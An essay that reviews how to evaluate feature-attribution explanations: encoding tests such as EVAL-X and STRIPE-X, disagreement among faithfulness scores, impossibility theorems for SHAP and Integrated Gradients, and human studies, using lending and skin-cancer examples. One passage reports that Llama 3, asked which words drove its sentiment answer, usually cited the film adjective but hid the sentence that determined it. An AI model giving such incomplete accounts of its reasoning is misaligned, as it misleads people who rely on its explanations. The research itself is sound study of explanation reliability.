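Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to care about superfluous features. When they refuse credit, they must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among groups of features, then names the groups with the largest contributions. A group that never affects the score contributes 0. If the notice must name four reasons, such a group is left out when at least four others counted against the applicant, but if only two did, the procedure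 has to fill the remaining places with groups that did not.

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

Some explanations pass tests of predictive power even though the values of the features they select contain no useful information. Researchers call this encoding. For example, a program might explain pictures of cats and dogs by revealing a single pixel. It examines the whole picture, then reveals the top-left pixel if the animal is a cat and the top-right pixel if it is a dog. Both pixels are black in every picture, so their values are useless. But an evaluator, a second model trained to predict the animal from the revealed pixel, can learn that top-left means cat. Its predictions will then be almost always right, and the revealed pixel will seem decisive.

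*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied existing methods that train a selector, which chooses the features, together with an evaluator. It showed that the selector can do the classification itself and encode the class in its choice of features. If the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the paper proved that the best solution under this training does this while selecting at most one feature.

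EVAL-X is an evaluator designed to detect encoding. It is trained on inputs from which, on average, a random half of the features is missing. Because the choice of which features to remove doesn't depend on the input's content, the evaluator cannot learn a code. The table shows how accurately one could identify handwritten digits from the pixels that each of four methods selected.

| Method | Accuracy with its own evaluator | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
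|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4 per cent is close to chance. REAL-X, the researchers' own method, trains its evaluator on random selections. Two radiologists also compared the four methods on 50 chest X-rays and strongly preferred the regions REAL-X selected.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave the problem a general definition. Let y be the label, v the set of features that an explanation cites and a their values. The explanation encodes if, for some explanations that actually occur,

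P(y given that v has values a and the method chose v) ≠ P(y given that v has values a).

In words, the method's choice of these features is informative even to someone who already knows their values. For the cat and dog pixels, the left-hand side is close to 1 for the correct animal, and the right-hand side is 0.5 if the two animals are equally common.

The definition also covers explanations that hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In a lending version of one of Puli and colleagues' examples, a lender approves 90 per cent of new customers with high incomes and rejects 90 per cent of those with low incomes. For existing customers, it applies the same rates to good and bad repayment records. Half of the applicants are new, half have a high income, half have a good record, and the three features are independent. The explanation cites income for new customers and the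 repayment record for existing ones, but never mentions customer status. Someone who knows only that an applicant has a high income should put the probability of approval at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Someone who also knows that the explanation cited income can infer that the customer is new, which raises the probability to 0.9.

Existing tests handle this example badly. ROAR removes the cited features throughout the data and trains a new model on the rest. The encoding explanation gets the best possible result because the remaining features predict nothing. One version of EVAL-X averages the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so scores nearer 0 are better. The encoding explanation scores −0.44, which is correctly worse than the −0.33 for an explanation that also cites customer status. But an explanation that always cites status alone scores only −0.69, below the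 encoding explanation, even though it does not encode.

Puli and colleagues created STRIPE-X by subtracting a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is proportional to how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond what their values reveal. They tested STRIPE-X on pictures in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal patches supplied the label.

| What the explanation cites | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
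|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that the colour points to | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position is a code for the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Higher scores are better in all three columns, and only STRIPE-X ranks both encoding explanations last. When the researchers ran REAL-X on these pictures and limited it to one patch, it selected the animal without the colour every time, so it produced encoding explanations even though it was designed to prevent them. This does not show that it also did so on the chest X-rays, but the radiologists' approval could not have ruled that out, because omitting a feature does not make the cited ones look less sensible.

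They found the same pattern in Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives as they were or instructed the reader to swap them. They then asked the model for the sentiment and all the words it had based its choice on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, it cited the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective this was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 threshold that separates encoding from non-encoding explanations in this task.

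STRIPE-X is a good test for hidden features, but passing it is not evidence of relevance. An explanation that cites shoe size for every applicant never encodes, because a choice that never varies carries no information. If the penalty for encoding is large enough, this explanation would score higher than one that correctly cites income but conceals customer status.

Papers also reach different conclusions about how well EVAL-X resists encoding because they use different versions of the score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, measure accuracy and report that explanations can encode the label and still get the best possible results. To score well on accuracy, an explanation only has to cite words that make the right label slightly more likely than the wrong one. Puli and colleagues use log-probabilities and prove that an explanation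 with the best score cannot encode, since this version also requires the evaluator to be as confident as it would be with the whole input.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retrained models

Removing words from a review, or blanking out parts of a picture, produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. If the model's score falls, the cause may be the loss of an important feature or the unusual input. Hsia and colleagues changed how text classifiers behaved on incomplete inputs only, so predictions and explanations for ordinary film reviews stayed the same. With the sign of sufficiency reversed so that higher is better, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can add up to at most 1. The change raised their average sum from 0.14 to 0.78. Randomly highlighted words then scored better than standard attribution methods had on the unmodified models. A developer could therefore improve the reported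 scores without improving any explanation that a user sees.

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a specified family of changes to within a chosen margin and the model's training included changes of that kind. This makes the test fairer, but only people who control the training can use this remedy, which excludes auditors who receive a finished model.

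Retraining, as in ROAR, removes the mismatch by giving a new model incomplete inputs in training as well as in testing. But as Hsia and colleagues object, the new model is not the one we wanted to explain. If we replace the income of all the first lender's past applicants with "low", the lender's own model rejects all 400 and agrees with the original decisions in 75 per cent of cases. A new model trained without income can use shoe size instead and agree in 97.5 per cent. Retraining therefore makes income seem hardly to matter, although the lender's model depends on it completely. The result does reflect what the data contain, and would be useful to someone who wanted to know whether the lender could stop asking about income.

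Jethani and colleagues add that a retrained model can learn the codes in encoding explanations. They also report a widely cited result from the paper that introduced ROAR, that many gradient-based attributions are often no better than assigning importance at random. Because that result came from retraining, it is stronger evidence about what information the selected features contain than about what the original networks used.

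Randomisation checks are a weaker test. They replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, or train the network on random labels, and recompute the attributions. If the attributions look much the same, they cannot reflect what the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced these checks in 2018, found that even networks with random weights or labels gave explanations that seemed acceptable. The checks are useful for rejecting methods, as was the watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues, in which an edge filter behaved like an attribution. Passing them proves little. Grad-CAM has passed a version with random weights, but so could a method that gave half the credit to a dummy feature, as long as its scores changed when the weights did.

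*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a similar idea to examine attribution methods and faithfulness scores together, with language models trained on data in which neither particular words nor positions signal the class. If an attribution method still consistently favours some words or positions, the preference probably comes from the method, and a reliable faithfulness score should rate that method poorly. The paper notes that this is a hard case for the scores, because removing any word from the input may have little effect on such a model's output.

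### Why the scores disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in opposite orders even when both are measured correctly. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a high income and a clean record, or both a guarantor and a deposit. An applicant has all four, and removing a feature means setting it to "no".

| Cited features | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
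|---|---|---|
| Income, clean record | 0 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor | 1 | 1 |

Income and the clean record are enough for approval, so they get the best sufficiency score. Removing them doesn't change the decision, because the guarantor and the deposit are also enough. Removing income and the guarantor blocks both routes to approval, but keeping only those two completes neither route. The sufficiency score therefore favours a minimal sufficient set, while comprehensiveness favours a minimal change set.

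Shanklin and colleagues show that these two scores and infidelity can each reverse the order given by either of the others. They analyse eight measures by which altered inputs each one uses, which model response it counts as favourable, and how it combines the results. They conclude that the measures disagree mostly because they test different claims. A list of features can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the list doesn't show which. On this view, one should decide what the explanation is supposed to assert and choose a measure that tests it, rather than look for one correct measure.

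This argument is convincing for the example above, where each score correctly measures something different. But unfamiliar inputs can make a score wrong even about what it is meant to measure. A wider choice of measures also doesn't help detect superfluous features if every measure is based on keeping or removing the whole cited set. Testing whether each cited feature is needed requires removing the features individually. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring stability as a complement to faithfulness.

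When a language model writes text, its memory can supply the same information as the prompt, and this redundancy is hard to remove. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the two scores to find which sentences in a prompt led to a sentence in the answer. It prompts the model with only the selected sentences, then with everything else, and uses another model to judge whether the new text still supports the original sentence. For every attribution method tested, removing the selected sentences had a limited effect, because the model could write plausible text from memory. A poor comprehensiveness score may therefore mean that the explanation cites the wrong sentences, or that it cites the right ones and the model didn't need them.

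Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, commonly use three criteria, which deal with redundancy and superfluous parts separately. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole network when everything outside it is disabled. It is complete if the circuit and the network still match after any of the circuit's parts are disabled in both. It is minimal if each part matters once some set of other parts is removed. For the inputs of the OR model at (1, 1), {income} is faithful but incomplete, because disabling income stops the circuit from approving while the whole model still approves through the guarantor. {Income, guarantor} meets all three criteria. Adding shoe size would violate minimality, which has no counterpart in sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Minimality means something different in "minimal sufficient set",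 which would allow only one of the two inputs. The criteria apply only to the task and the method of disabling parts that the researchers chose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "explanatory faithfulness" more generally for how well an explanation fits a model, and require explanations of a network's internals to be causal and falsifiable.

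### Whether an irrelevant input can be a useful simplification

All these tests treat departures from the model as errors, but useful scientific explanations often contain deliberate falsehoods. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact, although they do. In *SIDEs* (short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations"), Sullivan (2024) argues that explanations of models should be judged like such idealizations, by whether their distortions serve a purpose and not simply by whether they are false.

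Sullivan's main standard comes from Strevens, who holds that an idealization may distort only factors that make no difference to what is being explained. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between gas particles hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so ignoring them is harmless and draws attention to the factors that matter. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, whose developers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The assumption saved computation but shifted blame from roads to farms, and the developers later removed it.

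Her framework asks whether an explanation has an appropriate purpose, whether the kind of idealization suits that purpose, whether the explanation passes tests that reflect the aims of that kind of idealization, and whether its users understand its limits. For the third step, she considers several rules:

- **Map.** A simplified model gives the same output as the original for every input.
- **Elimination.** If one removes any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the original model's output stays the same.
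- **Probability.** Either rule holds with a probability above some threshold.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as idealizations of this kind. For the map rule, she has direct evidence from a comparison in which the best attribution method agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time. For the elimination rule, she relies on experiments in which researchers manipulated both methods into hiding the most important feature, and she says she knows of no test that captures the rule. The sufficiency score comes close, but it measures only the effect of removing all the uncited features at once, while the rule also requires the output to stay the same when any smaller group of them is removed.

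Neither the map rule nor the elimination rule excludes irrelevant features. The map rule ignores which features an explanation cites. The elimination rule tests only the features an explanation leaves out, so an explanation that cites an irrelevant feature such as shoe size has one fewer feature to test, and one that cites every feature passes automatically. The aim behind the rules is stricter, because Strevens wants the smallest set of factors that still entails the outcome. A test that reflected this aim would also have to remove the cited features.

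Citing an irrelevant input as a reason is hard to defend as an idealization of Strevens's kind. The gas law uses a false assumption about particle interactions to show that they don't matter. An explanation could treat shoe size similarly by describing the lender's rule for people with large shoes and adding that the rule is the same for other sizes. But an explanation that gives large shoes as a reason for approval falsely implies that shoe size matters. Leaving out a feature with a tiny effect can be a legitimate simplification, but adding one with no effect makes the explanation longer as well as false.

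The best candidates for an exception are explanations that group inputs. The Wells Fargo procedure combines related measures into broader factors, such as credit history. If the model ignores one of those measures, citing "credit history" includes an irrelevant input, but the applicant gets a shorter and more familiar explanation. Similarly, a lender whose model uses only monthly income could cite annual income to an applicant, because a higher salary would change both. The same explanation would mislead an engineer trying to find which field to repair. Even for the applicant, a group is a safe simplification only if its members change together. Otherwise, someone who hears "credit history" could spend a year improving the measure that the model ignores, with no effect on the decision.

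Irrelevant features can also be more tolerable for some purposes, though this doesn't make them idealizations. Subhash and colleagues describe a scientist who uses a model to look for protein interactions and would rather check some false leads than miss a real one. This scientist can accept a list with irrelevant features because expert knowledge and further experiments will remove them. A loan applicant usually has no such way to identify the irrelevant features.

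## Which criteria a safety decision needs

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use a skin-cancer classifier and knows that some photographs contain rulers. The decision could rest on any of four claims: that the classifier used the ruler in a particular photograph, that its output never depends on rulers, that removing the ruler would change a particular diagnosis, or that a repair will stop rulers from causing further mistakes. Each claim needs its own kind of relevance and test. In the table, X is the ruler or any other feature.

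| Claim | Relevance needed | Test that supports it | Harm from citing an irrelevant feature | Harm from omitting a relevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model used X here | X is an actual cause of the output, given the steps the model took | Change X and the model's internal steps, separately and together | People blame the wrong feature for the decision | The fault behind the decision stays hidden |
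| The model does not depend on X | X is a dummy feature over a stated range of inputs | A proof, or many runs that vary X while the other features take different values | Developers reject or retrain a sound model | An unsafe model goes into use |
| Changing X would change the decision | X is a minimal change set by itself | Change X, along with anything that changes with it in the world, and run the model | Someone changes X and nothing happens | Someone overlooks a way to change the decision |
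| A repair will stop the failure recurring | The repair deals with every set of features that can produce the failure | Run the repaired model on new cases in which X and the correct answer do not go together | The repair removes something harmless or useful | The failure returns through another feature |

The answers can differ even for one photograph. Suppose that, as in the OR model, either a ruler or a doctor's pen mark is enough to make the classifier output "cancer", and that a photograph of a harmless mole contains both. Removing the ruler alone does not change the diagnosis, but the classifier still depends on rulers, because removing one would change its output for a harmless mole without a pen mark. Whether it used the ruler in this photograph depends on its internal steps. A repair that stopped rulers from affecting its output would not correct this diagnosis, because the pen mark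 would still produce it. An explanation that cites only the ruler gives a minimal sufficient set, but anyone planning a repair needs to know about the pen mark too.

### When omission is worse than excess

Omitting a relevant feature is usually worse than citing an irrelevant one when people use an explanation to decide whether a model is safe. Someone who sees "ruler" on a list of important features can remove the ruler from some photographs and run the classifier again. If the diagnoses never change, the mistake has wasted only a little time. If the ruler does matter but the list omits it, nobody has a reason to run this test.

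Some omissions are hard to avoid when an explanation covers a single input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause in one of these misclassified pictures because the picture contained no patch to highlight. The researchers found the cause by tracing predictions back to the training pictures that had influenced them.

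The argument for tolerating irrelevant features in an explanation holds only if someone checks the cited features, which loan applicants usually cannot do. If the list of features has a fixed length, irrelevant ones can also displace relevant ones. A list of every feature omits nothing, but it doesn't help the reader choose what to check.

An unnecessary repair can also make a model worse. For example, a developer might mistake a suppressor variable for a false clue and make the model ignore it. Developers therefore need to know what a feature does as well as whether it matters.

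False alarms also become a bigger problem when faults are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models rely on a hospital's tag in X-ray images. An attribution method flags all 50, but it also flags 285 (30 per cent) of the 950 sound models. Only 15 per cent of the flagged models are faulty. The method is still useful if a second test can separate the 50 from the 285. Rejecting every flagged model would discard more than five sound models for each faulty one.

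### Why adding up does not reveal a model's behaviour

In practice, people often skip the second test and infer a model's behaviour from the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attributions cannot support this inference without further assumptions. The class has two defining properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus the average output over a reference distribution, which the paper calls the baseline.
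- **Linearity.** If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The baseline can be a single reference input, as it usually is for Integrated Gradients.

The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output changes when one feature varies within a small interval around its actual value. This person has two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output stays the same", and must choose between them using only the attribution for one input. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. The theorem states that

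specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination than random guessing.

The first main assumption is that the feature varies continuously around its actual value and the baseline includes some values outside the small interval. The second is that the class of possible models can combine either local behaviour with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

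The proof relies on the fact that completeness makes an attribution score depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1 on income alone, and half of the past applicants have incomes spread evenly between £50,000 and £70,000. For an applicant who earns £60,000, the attribution to income must equal their score minus the average score.

| Scores from £50,000 to £70,000 | Score for all other incomes | Attribution to income at £60,000 |
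|---|---|---|
| Rise from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Stay at 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fall from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rise from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first three models, a small rise in income would help the applicant, make no difference, or do harm, yet income's attribution is 0.2 in all three. Its attribution is 0 in the last two models, although income matters locally in only one of them. These models jump at the edges of the range, whereas the proof uses continuous ones. Linearity extends the argument to forms with many fields, because income's attribution stays the same if the model ignores the other fields or adds separate functions of them.

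Bilodeau and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour near the input and that number as its attribution. So for each hypothesis about the local behaviour, some model fits it and would have produced the observed attribution.

Researchers studying cancer trials concluded that rules for excluding patients had no effect on a measure of survival if the rules' Shapley values were close to zero. If each rule is either applied or not, the theorem as stated does not cover this case, because it requires features with more than a few possible values. The inference is still unsafe, because in the four-row model of document requests, being an existing customer had a Shapley value of 0 although it determined the output.

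### Whether the worst case is typical

A worst-case theorem would matter less if the models that produce the worst case were rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore study the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a range of baselines, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in 25 to 50 per cent of the models.

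They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether each method could be used to determine if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. To find the right answers, they varied each feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and ran the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

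The results for tabular data matter more than those for images, where each feature was a single pixel. A safety reviewer would rarely need to know the effect of one pixel. A ruler or a hospital tag in an image covers many pixels, and an attribution could be more reliable for the whole region than for any pixel in it.

The theorems do not rule out several uses of attributions. Someone who wants to explain the difference between an output and the average can still use complete attributions, which divide that difference correctly. For linear models, most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour exactly, so knowing that a model is simple can make an attribution informative. Plain gradients are not complete, and the same paper proves that they can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The theorems also do not cover minimal sufficient sets, which are not scores that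 add up to the output, or attributions combined with other evidence about the model.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. They prove that this works for detecting whether a feature affects the output, provided the output cannot change too fast as the input changes.

Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. If changing the feature moves the output by at least ε at some point, the output must also differ from its original value at nearby points, up to a distance of ε/L on either side. If this whole stretch lies inside an interval of length δ, a randomly chosen point in the interval falls within it with a probability of at least 2ε/(Lδ). After n random trials, the probability of having detected the effect is at least

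1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

False alarms cannot occur, because the output of a model that ignores the feature never changes. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each trial has a 40 per cent chance of detecting an effect, so five trials have a 92 per cent chance.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when features matter only in combination. For ten pixels under a watermark and the same limits, the paper's estimate is about 20,000 runs. Random trials over every pixel of a ruler would take too many runs to be practical. Removing the whole ruler takes one run per photograph, but the result applies only to that way of removing it, and the edited picture may be unlike anything in the training data. The guarantee also requires a known value of L, which is often unavailable or very large for a neural network.

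Direct tests can also establish whether a model relies on a cue across many inputs. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, begins with existing examples that contain a cue but whose correct label is not the one usually associated with it. If the classifier gives the associated label more often for these examples than for examples without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. For the skin-cancer classifier, this would mean comparing how often it answers "cancer" for photographs of harmless marks with and without a ruler.

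This comparison is not proof, because harmless marks that doctors photographed with a ruler may look more like cancer than those they photographed without one. *UNMASK* uses the comparison only for screening. Its second stage uses counterfactual examples, which change the cue and keep the rest of the text as similar as possible. The equivalent for photographs is to remove the ruler and leave the skin unchanged.

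High accuracy on the usual test data is weak evidence that a repair has worked. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data. If rulers accompany cancer in both, a classifier that still relies on rulers will score well. The test set needs cancers without rulers and harmless marks with them, and reviewers should check accuracy separately for each group. Even then, the result covers only the cues that someone thought to separate from the diagnosis.

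Attributions can help with that last difficulty by suggesting cues to test. The same study describes SpRAy, which groups the heat maps of many pictures by similarity. For example, a group of maps that all highlight a corner of the picture might lead a reviewer to find a tag there. An attribution method used this way can be wrong about some pictures, as long as reviewers test its suggestions before acting on them.

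### Whether attributions help people find faults

Suggesting cues is useful only if people notice the important ones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting faults in networks. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of training pictures, so that networks learned to associate it with that class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85 per cent of its answers switched to the associated class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every signal and class.

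They then asked 200 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. One group learned in advance that the classifier might rely on misleading signals, and the other did not. Participants saw only the classifier's predictions or also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

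| Explanation | Effective without a warning? | Effective with a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture | No | No |
| TCAV, which measures the influence of a concept that the user chooses | No | Only for visible signals |
| A ranking of the most influential training pictures | No | No |

This part of the study tested only one feature-attribution method, SmoothGrad, so the result does not show that every attribution method would fail. The researchers' computational tests suggest why people had difficulty. When a picture contained a visible signal, several attribution methods highlighted it in faulty networks, though they were less successful when the signal was blur. When the picture did not contain the signal, the explanations of faulty and normal networks were too similar to identify the fault reliably. Attributions also sometimes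 highlighted a signal in networks that did not use it, as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

The researchers tested their networks directly, without using attributions, which they could do because they knew what to add to the pictures. A reviewer who suspects a particular cue can run the same kind of test. Attributions could therefore help most when nobody suspects the right cue, but they did not help participants in that situation.

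*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown signals, and it proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. The two findings are compatible, since explanations of faulty and normal networks may differ in ways that a statistical measure detects and people do not. If so, comparing explanations with a program might be more useful to a safety team than showing them to reviewers.

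In Nguyen and colleagues' study of everyday photographs and dog breeds, participants had to notice when an individual label was wrong, rather than find a planted fault. About two-thirds of the labels in the test set were wrong.

| What participants saw besides the label | Correct judgements: everyday photographs | Correct judgements: dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
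| Confidence score and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence score and Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence score and three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation highlights the part of a picture that most supports the label. When the pictures showed dog breeds, people who used it did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. That comparison includes pictures that the researchers had altered to deceive the classifier. For ordinary everyday photographs, after adjusting for how often each kind of picture occurs, people who saw heat maps reached up to 88.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.8 per cent for those who saw only the confidence score.

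*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that parole decisions improved when people received explanations about fairness. But the researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations to control the bias. The result is evidence about how people use explanations designed by researchers, and an actual attribution method might not produce such explanations.

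*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares different versions of Shapley values with no explanation, and measures accuracy, confidence and time. Measuring confidence separately matters because explanations could increase people's trust without improving their decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby et al. (2025) gave some lay participants an accurate model and others an inaccurate one, with various explanations or none. A safety decision needs evidence from comparisons like this, because an explanation that makes people accept good advice more readily may make them accept bad advice too.

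### Explanations that change when someone reruns them

A reviewer also needs to know whether the method would give the same explanation if it were run again. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated SHAP explanations of the same outputs from the same trained models. SHAP usually fills in missing features with values from a random sample of the data, and different samples can produce different explanations.

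For example, a network classified one applicant as a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. In one run, the three most important features were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the applicant's checking account and credit history. A lender that relied on SHAP for the reasons it must state when refusing credit could give this applicant two lists with no reasons in common.

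This applicant was an extreme case. In a typical case from the same dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of five runs. The table shows how often the most important feature changed for one type of neural network, with 100 sampled records per run.

| Dataset | Cases | Two runs disagree on the top feature | Five runs do not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
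| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The size of the scores was a poor guide to whether the feature ranking was stable. Two lists of scores can be numerically close but rank the features differently when several features have similar scores. Explanations could also be unstable even when the model's confidence in its prediction was high.

Larger samples reduce this instability. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features changed in 49 per cent of comparisons with 100 records and in 19 per cent with 1,600. On the diabetes data, using all the training records and all combinations of the eight features almost eliminated the disagreement. Much of the instability therefore comes from estimating Shapley values rather than from the values themselves. But even with only 100 records, one run for the 9,000 cases in Give Me Some Credit took about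 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

Summarising the data with a few representative records, selected by K-Means clustering, also produces explanations that hardly change between runs. But this changes the reference distribution, so a reviewer who chooses the method for its repeatability can end up further from the intended explanation than with ordinary random samples. For decision trees on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, K-Means summaries gave a different top three features from the full training data in 89 per cent of comparisons, while random samples did so in 6 per cent.

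Repeatability alone is not evidence of relevance. Sengupta and colleagues propose the score 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation under small disturbances. A method that gives every applicant the same explanation, crediting shoe size regardless of what the model used, would get a perfect score of 1.

Whether an explanation should stay the same also depends on what has changed. Rerunning SHAP on the same model and input should not produce new reasons. Sengupta and colleagues want explanations to stay similar when retraining hardly affects the predictions, but a retrained model could switch from using monthly income to using annual income and still treat every real applicant as before. An unchanged explanation would then be wrong for someone who has to maintain the system.

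### Agreement between methods

Without a known correct explanation, one might compare several methods and trust what they agree on. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, develop this idea from the practice of checking scientific results by independent means. They propose two criteria, each of which requires both similarity and difference:

- **Explanatory robustness.** Different methods with the same goal give the same explanation of the same model or output, and different explanations of different ones.
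- **Explanation method robustness.** Each method by itself gives similar explanations in similar cases and different explanations in different cases.

Requiring explanations to differ where they should is valuable because methods that share a flaw can easily agree. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, the five attribution methods agreed strongly on a single network. Comparing networks trained on different data would have exposed the flaw, because the explanations should have differed and did not.

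The models in the impossibility proof are a harder case. For the lender that scores applicants on income alone, every complete attribution must equal the applicant's score minus the average score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore give exactly the same attribution if they use the same baseline, whether a small rise in income would help or harm the applicant. Their agreement follows from a shared definition, so it is no evidence of what a small change would do. Testing for difference would reveal this only if someone happened to compare two models with the same attribution and opposite local behaviour, like those in the table.

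Methods can also make the same error because they depend on the same data. If large shoes accompany high income among past applicants, conditional SHAP and a substitute model fitted to the records may both attribute decisions to shoe size, even if the model ignores it. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the model uses shoe size. A better check would be a method that fails in a different way, such as running the model on applications in which shoe size and income do not match.

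Schuster and Boge acknowledge that all methods may agree and still be wrong. They treat their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for trust, and leave it to future experiments to determine how closely meeting them is associated with correct explanations. But even as necessary conditions, the criteria can be too strict. In the OR model, one method might cite the applicant's high income and another the guarantor, and both would be right.

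A correct method can also give different explanations in very similar cases. Suppose the second lender's threshold for high income is £40,000, and two applicants with guarantors earn £39,999 and £40,001. The lender approves both, but the guarantor is the only minimal sufficient set for the first applicant, while income alone is also sufficient for the second. A method that reported every minimal sufficient set would give the two applicants different explanations, and a rule that penalised this difference would favour a less accurate method.

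Reviewers should therefore treat conflicting attributions as a reason to investigate. If two methods differ on whether a classifier uses rulers, the reviewer should first check whether both measure the same thing and use the same reference data. If they do, testing the classifier on photographs with the rulers removed will provide better evidence than a third attribution method that agrees with one of them.
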